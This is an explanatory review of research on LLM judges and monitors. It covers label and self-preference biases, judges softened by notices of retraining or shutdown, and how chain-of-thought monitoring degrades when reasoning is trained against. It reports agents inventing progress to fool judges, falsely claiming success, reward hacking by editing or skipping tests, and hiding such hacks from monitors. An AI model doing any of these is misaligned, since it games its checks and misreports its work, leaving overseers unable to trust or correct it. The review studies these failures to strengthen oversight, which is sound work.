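In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested three recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, for label effects. He used four texts of his own, including a piece on junior chess in Wales and a model answer to an economics exam question. Each model scored each text from 0 to 10 under six filenames, such as `Document_from_Claude.md` and `Document_from_Sergey.md`. Popov repeated every combination 152 times, enough to detect very small differences.

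Sol and Argon gave average scores 0.09 and 0.20 points lower when the filename contained an AI model's name than when it was neutral or contained "Sergey", while Sonnet's average was 0.12 points higher. The effects on some individual texts were larger. Sonnet scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename named Claude than when it named a rival model, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. Across all four texts, its scores were 0.10 points lower with Claude's name. Argon scored the exam answer 0.24 points higher with "Chen" in the filename than with "Sergey", but the book extract 0.35 points lower.

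In a second experiment, Popov had the three models write 90 texts, then split the variation caused by the labels into a part common to all texts and a part specific to each text. The common part accounted for 64% of the variance with Sol, 63% with Argon and 18% with Sonnet. Popov concludes that the text-specific part is often stronger, but in these results that is clearly true only of Sonnet.

In GRPO training, if every response in a group carries the same label, a constant bonus from that label cancels out, as the bonus for Hindi replies did, but an effect that varies between responses does not.

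Popov also found that the way a text reaches the judge can matter as much as the label. In a small trial with the exam answer, when the prompt contained the filename and the text, Sonnet's average was 3.56 with a neutral filename and 4.25 with Claude's name. The averages were 5.57 and 5.58 when another Claude model passed Sonnet the same text, and 4.77 and 4.49 when Sonnet opened an uploaded file. A developer who tests for label effects should therefore use the same software that will run the judge.

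### Telling a judge that the work is its own

A label that names a model could affect a judge because of the model's reputation or because the judge favours its own work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated these effects by using labels that named no model and called the work either the judge's own or that of "another language model". They also removed writing style from the comparison by having ten recent models rate sets of story ingredients instead of written stories. Each set contained 20 ingredients, such as events and characters, that one of the models had chosen from a list of 200.

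All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled "own" than to work labelled "other", by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. Who had actually chosen the ingredients made no measurable difference. Compared with their scores for unlabelled work, six judges both raised their scores for "own" work and lowered them for "other" work. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for "own" work, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "other" work.

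Chae and colleagues repeated the test with AI-written research proposals. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. A system in which a model reviews and improves its own drafts could easily include such a label.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a smaller effect in a different task. Claude models graded how safely an agent had behaved in a set of transcripts. Some transcripts showed clear misconduct, such as the agent giving itself extra permissions. The prompt attributed each transcript either to Claude or to another company's model, though a small Claude model had produced them all. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured the Claude label by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. An earlier version of Mythos Preview favoured it by less than 0.1 points, not significantly different from zero.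 Claude Haiku 4.5 showed clearer favouritism, especially when its system prompt reminded it that it was Claude.

The bias may be smaller here because misconduct in a transcript is easier to identify than a good set of story ingredients. That is encouraging for the safety audits in which Anthropic uses Claude as a judge. But the published figures are averages, and in Popov's experiment the effect on Sonnet 5.5 of seeing its own name also looked small until he separated the texts. An average that includes many clear transcripts could hide a bias that affects only borderline ones.

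### Telling a judge what its verdict will cause

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told judges what would happen to the model that had written a response. The judges, three open models, classified 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, first with a neutral system prompt and then with a short notice added. One notice stated that models with low scores would be retrained, another that they would be permanently shut down, and a third that models with high safety scores would reach millions of users.

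The notices had the most effect on borderline responses, which contain harmful information but present it as general knowledge. The table shows the share of these responses that each judge called unsafe on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Judge | No notice | Retraining | Shutdown | Wider release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
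| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

Unsafe verdicts fell in all nine comparisons, by 6.9% to 29.6% of the original rate. The promise of wider release produced the largest fall, although the paper's abstract connects that fall with the threats of retraining and shutdown, which produced falls of 6.9% to 21.5%.

Gupta and colleagues had expected the promise of wider release to make judges stricter, since a mistake would then affect more people. They suggest that any mention of high stakes makes a judge avoid conflict. A simpler possibility is that any extra text marked as important would have had a similar effect. The experiment can't rule this out because it didn't include a notice that left out the consequences.

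The result was also weaker on borderline responses from a second benchmark, WildGuard, where unsafe verdicts fell in only five of the nine comparisons. The paper reports average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across both benchmarks and all types of response, but the averages in its detailed results are only 0.3 to 2.6.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so the researchers searched 4,560 of its reasoning records for signs that it had considered the notice. They found no matches and conclude that reading a judge's reasoning won't reveal this bias. But the search may not have worked properly, because the search terms included common words such as "consequence" and "production", which would normally appear in some discussions of harmful content.

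Even so, there is little reason to give a judge this information. Whether a response is safe doesn't depend on what happens to the model that wrote it, and leaving out the notice has no downside.

### Judges favour their own answers without a label

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing labels solves the problem, using 620 medical questions from practising US doctors. Eight recent models answered every question, and each then ranked all eight answers from best to worst without seeing who had written them.

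A judge may rank its own answer high out of bias or because the answer is the best one, so Ansari and colleagues compared the place each judge gave its own answer with the average place the other seven judges gave it. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher. The table shows four of the eight judges, with average places calculated from the paper's win rates.

| Model | Place it gave its own answers | Place other judges gave them | Difference |
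| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

On 200 of the questions, the judges also ranked the answers with the models' names visible. The average difference fell from 1.24 places to 1.15, so hiding the names did nothing to prevent self-preference in this test. Removing the scoring criteria didn't help either.

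Other researchers have found that much apparent self-preference comes from uncertainty rather than favoritism. A judge that can't tell which of two answers is right will sometimes choose its own wrong answer by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge chooses its own wrong answer with how often it chooses another model's wrong answer to the same question. In reproductions of four earlier papers, the paper attributes an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertainty.

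Uncertainty doesn't explain the medical result well. A judge that ranked at random would put its own answers in the middle on average. That would look like self-preference in a weak model such as Qwen. But Opus 5 would then rank its own answers lower than the other judges did, and it actually ranked them higher.

Chae and colleagues also had their judges rate the story ingredients without labels. Kimi K2.6 scored its own choices 1.09 points higher than those of other models, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for choice quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The two studies' results may differ because a list of ingredients in fixed wording contains much less of a model's style and opinions than a medical answer does.

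In Popov's second experiment, only some judges favored ordinary prose by their own model family. With a neutral filename, Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected and Argon scored its own family's 0.55 points higher, but Sonnet scored its own family's 0.28 points lower.

### Disguising the author

Judges may recognise their own style, so a developer could disguise it. Mahbub and Feng tried this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025). Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices, then judged pairs of answers while able to see the passage. Mahbub and Feng looked at cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right.

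Replacing two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to prefer that answer. But when each judge rewrote the competing answer in its own words, so that both answers had the same style, self-preference became stronger than it had been originally. With no difference in style, the judges apparently relied more on whether they agreed with the answer.

Such agreement is hard to remove. If a model believes that a drug is the best treatment, it will recommend that drug as a doctor and approve the recommendation as a judge. This could explain part of the medical result too. Physicians haven't yet finished checking those answers, so the judge that favoured its own answer may have been right in some cases.

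A judge from the same model family as the policy may share some of its false beliefs, and in training it could give a higher reward to responses that repeat them than to correct ones. Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several model families. This makes a shared mistake less likely at the start, but training can still teach a policy to agree with whichever judges score it.

Removing labels is still worthwhile because it is cheap and prevents the effects that the labels themselves cause.

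### When a label is evidence

Some labels would be useful if they were true. An explanation of genetics from 1950 is probably out of date, and a judge that couldn't check it would have reason to prefer a newer one. That reasoning doesn't apply to short stories, but the date still moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices between them by 71 points.

An author's expertise can also be evidence when a judge has no other way to check a claim. But in training, all the responses in a group usually come from the same policy, so the author's name can't help the judge tell good responses from bad ones. When a developer compares different models, a model's name carries information about its past performance. But using that information would defeat the purpose of the test, because a model with a good reputation would get credit before the judge had read its answer.

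The origin of the sources an answer cites is different, because the verdict may depend on it. Suppose the airline's agent quotes the fare conditions accurately, but from a version that expired last year. A judge can catch the mistake only from the document's date. The medical study also includes the authority of an answer's sources among its five criteria, and a judge can't assess that without knowing where the information came from.

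The judges in that study saw only the questions and answers, so they had to rely on what each answer said about its sources. A policy in training could exploit this by attributing its claims to a respected medical journal, whether or not the journal had published them. As with tool outputs, a developer can prevent this by giving the judge the relevant passage, along with the publisher and date from the system that retrieved the document.

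## Web agents whose reasoning is shown to the judge

A user asked a web agent to find a hot-spring package in Beppu, Japan, from March 30 to April 2. The agent wrote that it needed to select March 30 for check-in, then clicked March 31. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed the run because the date was wrong. Researchers then rewrote the agent's reasoning to state that it had selected March 30 and that the website had confirmed the date. The judge passed this version, although the click and the screenshots were unchanged.

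This example comes from *Gaming the Judge* (2026), which tests whether an agent's account of its work can change a verdict on that work. It defines a trajectory as a sequence of K steps, each with an observation o (such as a screenshot), a piece of reasoning c and an action a:

T = (o₁, c₁, a₁), (o₂, c₂, a₂), …, (o_K, c_K, a_K).

The researchers rewrote the agent's reasoning at every step and left its observations and actions unchanged. Rewriting the reasoning can't turn a failed run into a successful one, so a reliable judge should give both versions the same verdict.

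The experiment used 800 trajectories from 659 tasks such as shopping, booking and filling in forms. Nine models served as judges, and each saw the task, the actions, the reasoning and the screenshots. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the agent's reasoning. Some rewrites changed only the style, making the agent sound more confident or more careful. Others changed the content by inventing progress, attributing failures to website faults that never occurred, or redefining the task to fit what the agent had done.

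### What a 90% increase means

Claims of invented progress in the agent's reasoning raised the false positive rate most, by 20 to 30 percentage points for both GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, a small open model. The false positive rate here is the share of failed runs that a judge passes. Changes of style alone typically added 5 to 10 points.

The paper's abstract reports increases of "up to 90%". This is a relative figure, the rise divided by the judge's starting rate, not a rise of 90 percentage points.

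| Judge | Failed runs passed, original reasoning | Failed runs passed, invented progress | Rise in points | Relative rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 56.5% | 27.3 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.6% | 23.1% | 7.5 | 48% |
| o4-mini | 6.4% | 13.9% | 7.5 | 117% |

The published rates imply that 360 of the 800 runs had failed. GPT-4o passed 105 of these with the original reasoning and about 203 with invented progress, while o4-mini went from 23 to about 50. o4-mini has the largest relative rise in the table only because it passed so few failed runs with the original reasoning. The rise in percentage points is more useful for estimating an agent's success rate, because it gives the share of failed runs that the judge newly counts as successes.

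A judge's accuracy on the original trajectories didn't predict how easily false claims of progress in the agent's reasoning would mislead it. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had nearly the same F1 score on those trajectories (0.850 and 0.855), but the false claims misled GPT-4o far more. Difficulty reading screenshots explains only part of this. When the researchers gave GPT-4o written descriptions of the screens instead, the false claims still raised its false positive rate by 17.5 percentage points.

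One weakness of the study is that GPT-5 decided whether 500 of the 800 runs had succeeded. One person checked 50 tasks and agreed with GPT-5 on all of them, but the published scores imply that either success or failure occurred at most four times in that sample. Wrong labels would probably distort the false positive rates more than the change between them, because both versions of a run have the same label.

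### Agents that sound successful

In that experiment, a separate model wrote the misleading reasoning. The researchers also ran a live test on 50 web tasks with two GPT-5 mini agents that wrote their own reasoning. They instructed one agent to describe any problems plainly and the other to sound confident and treat problems as minor.

The two agents had nearly the same true success rate, but the judges gave the confident one a much higher score. GLM-4.1V overestimated its success rate by 19.6 points and GPT-4o by 22.9. A leaderboard using either judge would rank it above an equally capable agent. With 50 tasks, these gaps amount to about ten runs. The instructions may also have changed what the agents did, so the rewriting experiment is better evidence that the reasoning itself sways judges.

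Agents also falsely claim success without being told to sound confident. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed runs by eight recent models on a customer-service benchmark where a program checks the final state of the database. The agent's last message claimed success in 36% of these runs. One reasoning model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, did this in 79% of its failures. Its reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

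Advani gave failed runs to three judges, who rated runs with confident claims 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs in which the agent admitted failure. Some of that difference is reasonable, because an admission of failure is good evidence of failure. But it also means that an agent can lower its score by being honest about a failure.

### Warnings, rubrics and missed successes

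*Gaming the Judge* tested two simple remedies, one of which was a warning to rely on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly. The warning reduced the rise caused by invented progress from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for both o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. For Pixtral 12B, a small open model, the rise fell only from 36 to 32.

The other remedy was to have the judge write a rubric listing what the task required, then check the run against each item. This helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning did.

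Giving the same judge more compute helped a little. Taking the majority of 32 GPT-4o verdicts instead of four lowered the relative rise in failed runs passed from 93% to about 84%. Claude Sonnet 4 improved more when it could reason for longer, but it still passed more failed runs after the rewriting.

The remedies also made judges reject more successful runs. The strongest ones lowered the share of failure verdicts that rewriting reversed, a relative reduction of 30–40%, but the share of successful runs that judges passed fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. With 440 successful runs in the dataset, a 10-point drop means 44 more of them were marked as failures. The researchers conclude that the remedies mostly make judges stricter without making them better at telling real progress from invented progress.

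Strictness matters less when a judge only ranks agents. If it is equally strict with every agent, it underestimates them all but may still rank them correctly. A judge that is swayed by confident reasoning can rank them in the wrong order.

### The same judge with and without the reasoning

Removing the reasoning would prevent this kind of manipulation. *Gaming the Judge* tested this on unaltered trajectories. Many judges then passed fewer of the successful runs, with a loss of about 13 points for o4-mini, and the runs they did pass were not much more likely to be real successes. The researchers suggest that judges need the reasoning to interpret the actions. For example, a record that the agent clicked element 147 means little to a judge that doesn't know what that element was.

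*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit from reasoning. People labelled all 931 of the paper's trajectories of agents operating Android phones. The table shows how often two judges agreed with those labels.

| What the judge saw besides the task and actions | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 screenshots and a list of screen elements | 84.3% | 86.9% |
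| 3 screenshots and the reasoning | 84.0% | 88.9% |
| 3 screenshots, the list and the reasoning | 84.3% | 90.1% |
| 48 smaller screenshots | 85.7% | 90.8% |

Adding the agent's reasoning to three screenshots raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy as a judge by about 1.6 points, but it was more accurate still with 48 low-resolution screenshots and no reasoning. This simple judge's highest accuracy, 90.9%, came with Gemini 3 Flash as the model, also without the agent's reasoning. A developer who can show the judge more screenshots may therefore lose little by leaving the reasoning out. The people who labelled the runs could read the agents' reasoning, so the comparison may slightly favour judges that read it too.

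Reading an agent's reasoning can make a judge less accurate. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained small Llama models to prefer one kind of choice, such as a larger payoff later, then gave them written rules that required the opposite. The models increasingly broke the rules and wrote justifications for doing so. A small monitor correctly flagged some of these answers when it saw only the rules and the answer, but approved them when it also read the reasoning. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the monitor, this happened in at most 2 of 60 cases. Howe and Carroll counted only cases where the reasoning misled the monitor, so their figures don't show whether it helped in others. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) similarly warns that rationalisation can mislead a monitor even if the agent isn't trying to deceive it.

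However, removing an agent's words doesn't make a poor judge accurate. Advani measured how well five judges could tell false claims of success from real successes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 with the full record, 0.64 without the agent's last message and 0.61 without any of the agent's text. The other four stayed between 0.47 and 0.58 in all three conditions. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached about 0.83 on new tasks, so the records contained evidence that the judges failed to use.

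### What the agent meant and what it did

An agent's reasoning can be evidence of what it was trying to do or of what happened. In the Beppu example, the agent originally wrote that it needed to select March 30. This suggests that it understood the request and clicked the wrong date by mistake, which the screenshots alone can't establish. In the rewritten reasoning, the agent claims to have selected March 30, but the recorded click contradicts this account of what happened.

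A judge should decide whether the task succeeded mainly from the recorded actions and tool outputs, because success depends only on what happened. The agent's reasoning can still help the judge find the relevant click or screenshot.

Intent matters when the question is whether an agent misbehaved. A coding agent might delete a failing test because the test seemed out of date or just to get a clean log, and the command is the same either way. In *A False Average*, Shiromani and Richter (2026) examined 1,095 coding runs in which an agent had cheated and found that the actions alone revealed the cheating in about 77% of them. Monitors depended on the agent's reasoning to catch most of the rest, and often missed those cases when the reasoning contained innocent motives.

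An admission is much stronger evidence than a statement of good intentions. Suppose a monitor initially estimates a 10% chance that the agent deleted the test to cheat. If 20% of cheating agents admit it in their reasoning and 1% of honest agents write something that looks like an admission, an admission raises the estimate to 69%. If 80% of cheating agents and 95% of honest ones state an innocent motive, such a statement lowers the estimate only to about 9%.

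These numbers are invented, but the asymmetry holds whenever both kinds of agent usually give innocent motives. A judge can therefore take admissions seriously and give reassurances little weight. This works only while cheating agents keep making admissions, and training against their reasoning can make them stop.

### Can a judge tell whether reasoning supports an answer?

A judge might also look for faults in the reasoning itself. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested this with 450 mathematics solutions in which people had marked every step as correct. The researchers replaced one step in the middle of each solution with a plausible one that didn't follow logically. In one test, the judge saw the solution up to that step and decided whether the step followed. In another, it saw the whole solution and had to find the faulty step, if there was one.

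| Result | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single step: rejected the faulty step | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Single step: rejected the correct original | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: reported a fault in the altered version | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution: named the exact faulty step | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole solution: reported a fault in the correct original | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

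The judges were fairly good at checking single steps. But when they read whole solutions, they reported a fault in 40–55% of the faultless ones, so an objection from one of these judges is weak evidence that the reasoning is unsound.

The judges were also poor at noticing gaps. Mittal and Arike removed 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution and asked the judges to score its completeness from 0 to 4. The judges' average scores ranged from 2.9 to 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 2.2 when it could compare the shortened solution with the full one, though no person checked those reference scores.

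All three judges are old models, and the tests covered only mathematics. A web agent's reasoning may be harder to check because it contains few symbols, and o4-mini missed faulty steps more often when they were mostly in words.

Even a perfect check of the logic wouldn't have caught the false claim in the Beppu example. "I have selected March 30, so the check-in date is correct" is a valid argument with a false premise, and only the click and the screenshots show that the premise is false.

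### Checking claims against the screen

*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to report what the health website WebMD says about burnout. The agent gave a confident answer, but its search had returned only loosely related pages, and the statement it attributed to WebMD never appeared on screen. The paper's judge first lists what the screenshots show, then checks whether the list supports each main claim in the agent's answer. It agreed with people's verdicts 89–97% of the time, compared with 58–72% when the same judge worked directly from the screenshots. The method checks the final answer, but a developer could also apply it to claims in the reasoning.

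Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, give screenshots priority over the agent's claims. Their Universal Verifier writes a rubric from the task before it receives the run. It scores the run once from the record of actions and again with the relevant screenshots, so a difference between the scores can expose a false claim. They compared it with the judge from WebVoyager, an older web benchmark. That judge receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer.

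| Judge | Failed runs passed, first set and second set | Successful runs failed, first set and second set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebVoyager judge with GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

Rosset and colleagues refined their verifier on the first set, so the second set is the fairer test. Switching to a newer model greatly reduced mistaken passes, and the new design reduced them further. But the verifier still marked almost a third of the successful runs as failures.

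*Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter evaluator that sees only the user's instruction and frames from a screen recording, not the agent's reasoning. It judged 84.7% of runs correctly, more than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. An agent can't sway the evaluator by inventing progress in its reasoning, but the evaluator also can't use anything the agent admits there or detect changes that never appeared on screen.

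Some of the newest judges are cautious about passing runs even when they can read the agent's reasoning. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), judges including GPT-5.6 assessed web runs from the user's goal, the actions and up to 400 characters of reasoning per step. Between 77% and 89% of the runs they passed were real successes, but they passed only 35–65% of the successful runs. The experiment used the agents' original reasoning, so it doesn't show whether reasoning that claims false progress would still mislead these judges.

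## Reasoning exposed to the reward at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

An AI agent had to repair a small code repository to make its tests pass. It wrote in its chain of thought that the tests checked very little and that a genuine solution would be hard, then decided it could "fudge" the result by making a verification function always return "true". OpenAI caught this during training because another model, GPT-4o, was checking the agent's transcripts for signs of cheating.

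*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an agent's reasoning helped a monitor catch it cheating. The agent was OpenAI's most capable model at the time, and the monitor was GPT-4o. During training, the agent had found two cheats that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other caused tests to be skipped. The researchers could find both cheats afterwards with a simple text search, which let them check what the monitor had missed. They gave GPT-4o two different views of the same runs.

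| What the monitor saw | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both cheats together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool calls and final outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| The same, plus the chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The monitor caught more cheating when it could read the reasoning, and its precision was only slightly lower. About 81% of the flags raised without the reasoning matched one of the two cheats, compared with 77% of those raised with it, and some of the other flags may have been for other kinds of cheating. The monitor also found rarer cheats that worked on only one task. The percentages in the table cover only cheats that a text search can find, so they may overstate the share of all cheating that the monitor caught.

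The reasoning of OpenAI's agent was much more reliable than the reasoning in the web-agent experiments, which researchers had rewritten to mislead the judge. The monitor's verdict didn't affect the agent's reward, so the agent had no incentive to make its reasoning look good.

### When the monitor's verdict affects the reward

Baker and colleagues then trained a less capable agent on similar coding tasks. The agent could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers counted a run as cheating if the code passed all the tests but failed some once the original tests were restored. The monitor, GPT-4o, read only the chain of thought. Under ordinary training the agent cheated more and more, but it described its plans so openly that by the halfway point the monitor caught almost every case.

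In a second version, the agent earned its reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor flagged nothing. This agent wrote more genuine solutions than the first and cheated less. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the share of cheating the monitor caught fell to nearly zero, because the agent's reasoning now read like ordinary planning even when it went on to change a test.

Both effects can come from the same reward. Suppose a genuine attempt passes the tests 30% of the time and a cheat always passes. The monitor flags 95% of cheats that the model discusses in its reasoning, 5% of those it doesn't, and no genuine attempts.

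| What the agent does | Average reward without the monitor | Average reward with the monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes a genuine attempt | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Cheats and discusses it | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Cheats without discussing it | 1.00 | 0.95 |

If the agent almost always discusses its cheats in its reasoning at first, the monitor makes genuine work more rewarding than cheating. But once the agent produces a few cheats without mentioning them, these get the highest reward, and training makes them more common.

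The researchers also tested the monitor as a filter on finished work, letting each agent try up to 32 times until the monitor accepted a solution. Midway through training, the ordinary agent often failed to get anything accepted, but few of its accepted solutions were cheats. The agent trained against the monitor always got a solution accepted. For about the first quarter of its training, it produced more genuine solutions than the ordinary agent and cheated no more often. After that, the share of its accepted solutions that were cheats rose quickly.

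A developer could in principle stop training at that point, but finding it requires a separate measure of cheating. Baker and colleagues had one only because they designed the tasks around a cheat that a program could detect. They recommend avoiding strong optimization pressure on the reasoning and accepting some loss of performance or extra expense, which they call a "monitorability tax".

The collapse was probably more complete than it would be in practice, because the monitor couldn't see the agent's actions and the cheats were simple. An agent may need to reason explicitly to carry out a complicated cheat, which would make the plan harder to leave out.

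*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety and asked developers to consider how their choices affect it. Its authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2026 all three companies disclosed training in which a model's reasoning was exposed to the reward.

### The error in Anthropic's reward code

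Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. These episodes came from operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

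Reward code that has access to the reasoning doesn't necessarily use it. A program that checks only the final answer ignores the reasoning, but a preference model (a reward model trained on choices between outputs) may be influenced by it. The 8% is therefore an upper limit on the share of episodes in which this error let the reasoning affect the reward. Anthropic confirms that preference models had access to the reasoning in some of the episodes.

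Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how the model reasons, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, one relevant test, a model tries to complete a secret side task without being detected. Among runs with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% in earlier models to about 3.8% in Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview is much more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and the error affected the training of both models, so comparing them can't isolate the error's effect.

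In a more reassuring test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This suggests that the model doesn't hide useful information in its choice of words, but the test can't show what it leaves out of its reasoning.

The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research describes two other incidents in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed to the reward signal, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to prevent this. A separate error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic's safety case for Mythos Preview doesn't depend much on readable reasoning. It is mainly worried that similar mistakes could contaminate other safety tests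 that a developer means to keep out of training.

### OpenAI's grader and a possible small effect

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this pressure. OpenAI then disclosed a similar mistake, which it had found by scanning past training runs. AI judges that helped set the reward could read the chain of thought during parts of the training of several recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's argument that this did little damage.

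For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected judge scored 1.5% of trajectories. Redwood couldn't tell whether that was a share of all the reinforcement learning or of only one portion. OpenAI offered two main lines of evidence:

- Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the judge's scores. A judge with access agreed with judges without access about as often as those judges agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly.
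- OpenAI's score for monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unaffected. It didn't rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood considers this moderately strong evidence against a large effect. A small effect on the judge is harder to exclude. If two judges without access to the reasoning disagree 3% of the time because of their prompts, the comparison could easily miss a further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning.

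Redwood describes one way a small effect could still matter. In its example, the policy mentions a misaligned goal, such as gaining power, in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the judge lowers the reward only in those. That is 1.5% × 0.1% of all trajectories, or 15 in a million (the review's figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake). Training could teach the policy to stop mentioning the goal without affecting the rest of its reasoning, so the monitorability score wouldn't change.

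Fifteen in a million can still be a lot of training. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens, which would put about 150 million tokens in the affected trajectories. To compare weak pressure with strong pressure, Redwood suggests that if the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth of the spread in rewards, training on N trajectories might change the reasoning about as much as training on N/10,000 trajectories in which it accounts for all of the spread. This assumes that the effects add up linearly, and Redwood knows of no strong evidence for or against this assumption.

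OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on reasoning. All but one used more affected samples than any released model had, and the pressure still didn't change the properties OpenAI studied, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties, but a habit of rarely mentioning misaligned goals might change at a different rate.

Redwood concludes that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. It puts the chance that the training suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or something similarly worrying at about 3%. If it did, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do harm, but developers would lose an early sign that the model had such goals. The conclusion depends on trusting OpenAI. Redwood says the published evidence wouldn't convince a reader who suspected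 selective reporting, partly because the scale of the training is a commercial secret.

### A measured change at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the clearest evidence of damage in a company's own training. In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the report describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. The run wasn't part of any production model.

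| Measure | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Hacking-related wording | Fell by 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that happened silently | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first two changes are relative to the starting level. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks that the model didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. On this rough calculation, the model still disclosed most of its hacks but used far fewer telltale words. A monitor that searches for such words would have lost more of its ability to detect hacks than one that assesses the meaning of the text.

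In a comparable run after Google removed access to the reasoning, the amount of hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant throughout training.

### How well each case isolates the cause

The table compares the three companies' cases with OpenAI's earlier experiment.

| Training | Comparison available | Change in the reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baker and colleagues' coding agent | Same tasks, with and without the monitor in the reward | Monitor caught almost no cheating |
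| Google's small run | A comparable run without access to the reasoning | Less hacking-related wording, more silent hacks |
| GPT-5.4 Instant | A rerun of its training | No change in the monitorability score |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Its own score during training | Score fairly constant |
| Claude Mythos Preview | None that isolates the error | Unknown |

Baker and colleagues' experiment gives the strongest evidence of causation because the researchers chose what to change. Google's comparison gives the next strongest, but its "comparable" runs may differ in other ways. The quoted result for the second run covers only the wording, so it doesn't show how the share of silent hacks would have changed without the pressure.

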